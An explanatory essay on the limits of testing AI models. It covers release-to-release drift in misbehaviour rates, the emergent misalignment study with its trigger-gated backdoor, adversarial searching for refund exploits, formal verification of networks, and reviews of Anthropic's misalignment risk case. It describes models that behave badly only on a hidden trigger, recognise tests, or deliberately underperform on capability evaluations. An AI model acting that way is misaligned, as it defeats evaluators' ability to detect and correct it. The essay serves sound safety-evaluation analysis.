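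Checking a random sample of an assistant's real conversations would help an analyst judge how well tests forecast its behaviour in real use, because the assistant has no special reason to think those conversations are tests. Running more tests that the assistant can recognise as tests can't settle the question.

### A predictive model belongs to one version

Companies often replace the model behind a product while keeping the product's name and appearance. The next table gives the rates of four kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues measured in real use, again per 100,000 replies.

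| Behaviour | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The rate of hateful content more than tripled, then halved, then doubled in about seven months. Even a very precise measurement of GPT-5's rate would have been a bad predictor of GPT-5.1's. The rate for self-harm hardly changed until the last release, so an old record is sometimes a good guide, but it doesn't show which behaviours will stay the same.

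Later releases also changed in different directions. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 says the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the next model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also says evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

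Even a small amount of further training can change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), later published in *Nature*, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. In about 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of these questions, the model gave dangerous advice or expressed views such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

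The same insecure code did not have this effect when the users in the training examples asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The resulting model gave the disturbing answers almost only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about the trigger would have seen a normal model.

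Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers generally found the real results very surprising. This is weaker evidence than a failed forecast, because they were judging results already described to them. But it suggests that few of them would have thought to ask a model trained on insecure code about the future of humanity.

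If the airline retrains its assistant to handle hotel bookings, it should therefore rerun the March conversations on the new version to see whether the refund rule still holds. It should also replay a random sample of all the assistant's conversations, including those about baggage and seat changes, because the retraining may have changed behaviour unrelated to hotels or refunds.

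## Can testing support a claim about every possible input?

If the airline reruns the March conversations on every new version of its assistant, it can show that the refund rule is rarely wrong about conversations like those. It may also want to know that the assistant *never* does certain things, such as giving one passenger another's passport number, but no limit on the error rate, however low, can show that.

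### How many inputs are there?

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible twenty-token prompts. A billion different tests would cover one prompt in every 10^91. An assistant that misbehaved on one prompt in 10^50 would misbehave on 10^50 prompts in total and still almost certainly pass all billion tests.

Suppose a person would mispredict the AI on exactly one of N possible inputs. Testers who try n different inputs at random have an n/N chance of finding it, so for a 95 percent chance they would have to try 95 percent of all inputs. Showing that errors are rare takes far fewer tests. After 3,000 correct predictions on random inputs, testers can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 0.1 percent, whether there are a million possible inputs or 10^100.

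Testing can sometimes support a claim about every possible input even when there are too many to try, because many inputs may be equivalent. An adding machine for twenty-digit numbers can receive about 10^40 different pairs, far more than anyone could test. But the machine works on one column at a time, and each column receives two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes only 200 combinations. An engineer can test all 200 on one column, then inspect the wiring to confirm that the other columns are identical and that each passes its carry to the next. If both checks succeed, the engineer knows that the machine adds every pair correctly.

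Because of the wiring, the engineer has a reason to treat nearly all of the 10^40 sums as repetitions of tested cases. Many refund conversations are probably equivalent too, but nobody can yet tell which ones from a large language model's weights.

### When someone looks for the exception

Computer scientists call a claim about every input a worst-case claim. A claim about an error rate is an average-case claim, because the rate is an average over ordinary use. The difference matters most when someone is trying to find the worst case.

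Suppose a fraudster wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and each attempt independently has a 0.1 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one of 3,000 attempts succeeds is about 95 percent, and a script could make that many in an afternoon. Real attackers may need fewer, because they can learn from each refusal what to try next. If someone posts a successful wording online, a message that nobody sent in March could make up 1 percent of April's conversations, and the error rate in use would rise even though the assistant had not changed.

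Testers can also search for exceptions. Finding one disproves a claim about every possible input, but a failed search doesn't prove the claim. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers, programs that try either to prove that a neural network has a stated property or to find a counterexample. One set of 60 questions includes some with counterexamples that the set's creators made hard to find by standard methods.

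SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, uses one of those methods, which repeatedly nudges an input toward breaking the property. On 200 questions about ordinary image classifiers, it found 33 counterexamples, as many as any other entrant. On the set with hidden counterexamples, it found none, while the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, found 45.

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can alter certain networks so that no efficient tester who sees only inputs and outputs can distinguish them from the originals.

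### Trying every input

Testers can try every possible input if there are few enough of them. A network that takes the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions has 2^30 possible inputs, about a billion, and a computer that checks a million per second would finish in 18 minutes. With 60 questions, it would need about 36,500 years.

Network size affects exhaustive testing only because larger networks run more slowly. The airline could test even the largest language model exhaustively if it replaced the free-text box with a form. A form with two ticket types, a yes-or-no question about cancellation, five ways to pay and 50 routes can be filled in 1,000 ways.

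Testing all 1,000 prompts the form can produce would prove the refund rule only for those prompts. If the form also passed on the customer's name or the time of day, there would be far more than 1,000. The proof also requires the assistant to give the same reply to the same form every time. If the assistant samples its words at random, the airline has to run each form repeatedly, and the result is again only an upper limit on the failure rate.

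### Proving a property of a whole set of inputs

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property. For a neural network, the property is that every input in a specified set produces an output that meets a specified condition. A verifier uses the network's weights to work out the possible outputs for the whole set at once.

The network f(x) = max(0, x) − 5·max(0, x − 10), which passed a test with full neuron coverage and then failed at 12.5, shows how this works. Suppose someone wants to prove that the output is positive for every x from 1 to 12. A simple verifier finds the range of each unit separately, then assumes the worst combination of values. The first unit lies between 1 and 12 and the second between 0 and 2, so the output can't be lower than 1 − 5 × 2 = −9. This bound is too low to prove the property, but it doesn't disprove it either, because no single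 x makes the first unit 1 and the second unit 2.

The verifier therefore splits the inputs into smaller ranges and tries again.

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Output must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 1 to 12 | 0 to 2 | −9 and 12 |
| 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | 0 | 1 and 10 |
| 10 to 11 | 10 to 11 | 0 to 1 | 5 and 11 |
| 11 to 12 | 11 to 12 | 1 to 2 | 1 and 7 |

The last three rows cover every number from 1 to 12, and the output is positive in all of them, which completes the proof. The verifier has covered infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. The output is not always positive from 1 to 20, so no amount of splitting would prove that it is. The verifier would eventually try an input such as 20 and find an output of −30.

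Verifiers can also run out of time, because larger networks may need an enormous number of splits. The best verifiers combine tighter ranges with splitting. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the competition's main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182.

Some of these questions concern ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small neural networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

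Another set of questions is built from logic puzzles with up to 100 yes-or-no variables. Trying all 2^100 combinations at a million per second would take far longer than the age of the universe, but four verifiers solved all 100 puzzles. They did this by analyzing each network's structure, as the engineer did with the adding machine.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in a set whose networks have up to 37 million weights. These networks do jobs such as estimating how many records a database search will return. The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400, with at most 100 for each of 24 sets, so it must have settled at least some of the 18 questions about VGGNet-16. Some of those questions allow changes to only a single pixel, which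 makes them much easier than the size of the network suggests.

The questions about VGGNet-16 date from 2022, so the 2026 competition set no new record in size, though it grew in other ways. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes eight teams and 25 sets of questions. The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 30 sets.

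Language models are much larger than VGGNet-16. The larger of the two that Karvonen and colleagues trained to explain themselves has 397 billion weights, nearly 3,000 times as many. They are also transformers, which are hard to verify for their size. One set in the competition uses two transformers that classify images, which its creators cut down to two and three layers and about 70,000 weights to make verification feasible.

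A proof is also only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although most of the errors came from a single bug in one verifier. α,β-CROWN made one error. Vibecheck, which came second, made none. Two researchers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

Rounding is another difficulty. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds at every step, so a result very close to the boundary may depend on the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues used one fixed version of that software to make the judging repeatable, but acknowledge that this doesn't remove the problem.

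One entrant, SobolBox, samples many inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and answers "true" without proof if it finds no violation. It correctly answered "true" for 204 properties, nearly all of them for networks with five or fewer input variables, and gave only two wrong answers. Testing combined with a good search can therefore be a reliable guide to whether a violation is possible when there are few input variables, but a conversation has far more.

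### Certificates around a single input

A local robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a fixed distance of a particular input. For an image, that distance is usually the largest change allowed to any colour value.

Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 255. If every value may change by up to 2, an image can have as many as 5^3,072, or about 10^2,147, versions, far more than the 10^100 prompts. A single certificate proves that all these versions will get the same answer as the tested image, whereas the refund analyst has no such proof for untested inputs.

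Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained to make such certificates easier to obtain. One network classified 83.5 percent of 10,000 test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified the correct answer for 66 percent of them against changes of up to 2. It reached its 1,000-second time limit on another 6.6 percent. A similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 classified 57 percent correctly, and 35 percent were certified.

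The 66 percent is an average-case figure. Each certificate is a proof, but we can expect about two thirds of new photographs to have one only if they resemble the 10,000 tested. A cautious user who can wait up to 1,000 seconds could run the verifier on each new photograph and rely only on certified answers.

A small change is hard to define for text. Adding the four characters "non-" to "refundable" should reverse the assistant's decision, while a complete rewording may leave the request's meaning unchanged.

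One set of questions in the competition tries to deal with this for networks that recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, or when a medical question is risky. Its creators generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing all the lists. Verifiers then had to prove that a small classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the box. They proved 418 of the 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662.

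These proofs don't cover every rewording, because a phrasing that the creators never generated may fall outside the box. A counterexample may also be a list of numbers that no sentence would produce. The proofs cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 weights, not the much larger language model that supplies its numbers.

### What exactly would "never deceives" mean?

Even a verifier that could handle the largest language models would need the property written as a formula about numbers. This is straightforward for some properties. For example, another set of problems in the competition involves checking whether a network's plans for a power grid could overload a line by more than a stated amount, which engineers have equations for.

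"The assistant never deceives a customer" has no such equation. Translating it as "the assistant never writes a false sentence" would count an honest mistake or a requested short story as deception, and would miss statements that are true but misleading. Suppose a passenger with a non-refundable ticket asks about a cancelled flight, and the assistant replies that non-refundable tickets don't normally qualify for refunds. The reply is true, but the passenger may give up a refund because of it.

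A better definition might be that the assistant never tries to make a customer believe something it represents as false. To prove this, a verifier would need formulas that use the activity of the model's units to express what it represents as true and what it is trying to achieve. The verifier would also need a formula for what customers will conclude from a reply.

Researchers could train a second network to judge whether a model's replies are deceptive, then prove that it never labels one deceptive. The competition includes a simple case of this approach, in which one network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier proves that the estimate is close to the request. If the second network misjudges some pictures, the proof can hold even when a picture shows the car at the wrong distance. A proof that a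 model never deceives would likewise depend on the second network judging every possible reply correctly, which is another claim about every input.

"Never" also needs qualifying when a model samples its words, because every possible reply then usually has some chance of appearing unless the operator excludes unlikely tokens. A provable version of the claim might be that, for every prompt, the chance of a deceptive reply is at most one in a trillion. This would still cover the worst-case prompt, but it would allow for a deceptive reply in a rare random sample.

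### Limits on what the AI can do

The airline may be able to guarantee some things without proving anything about the language model. Suppose the assistant can only request refunds, and an ordinary payment program rejects any request for more than the ticket price. Then no conversation can produce a larger refund. Engineers need to verify the payment program and check that the assistant has no other way to pay, but they don't need to predict what the assistant will do.

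A limit on a model's skills can support a broad claim in the same way. If causing some harm requires a skill that the model doesn't have, the model can't cause that harm on any input, tested or untested. More generally,

Pr[harm] ≤ Pr[the model has the necessary skill].

If there is at most a 2 percent chance that the model has the skill, there is at most a 2 percent chance of the harm, even if we know nothing about how the model would behave.

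A review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, relied mainly on this kind of argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or tendencies that the developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

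Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and not because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk.

These judgements are compatible because they concern different claims. To rule out misalignment, Anthropic would have to show that no situation, even one its testers haven't thought of, would bring out a dangerous tendency. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some kinds of misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than it expects. To show that a catastrophe is unlikely, it is enough to show that the models would probably fail if they attempted one.

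Test results about a model's skills often extrapolate better than test results about its tendencies. Testers can ask for a skill directly, give the model help and let it try many times. If it still can't do the easier parts of a task, it probably can't do the whole task. To test for a hidden tendency, testers first have to guess what would bring it out. But a model might deliberately do badly on skill tests, which could also undermine an argument based on its limited skills. Anthropic's argument therefore starts with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation Anthropic lists is that they might have them.

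The argument also stops working as models improve. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's report, 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not establish a limit from the tasks alone. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

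By November, the margin looked smaller. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure.
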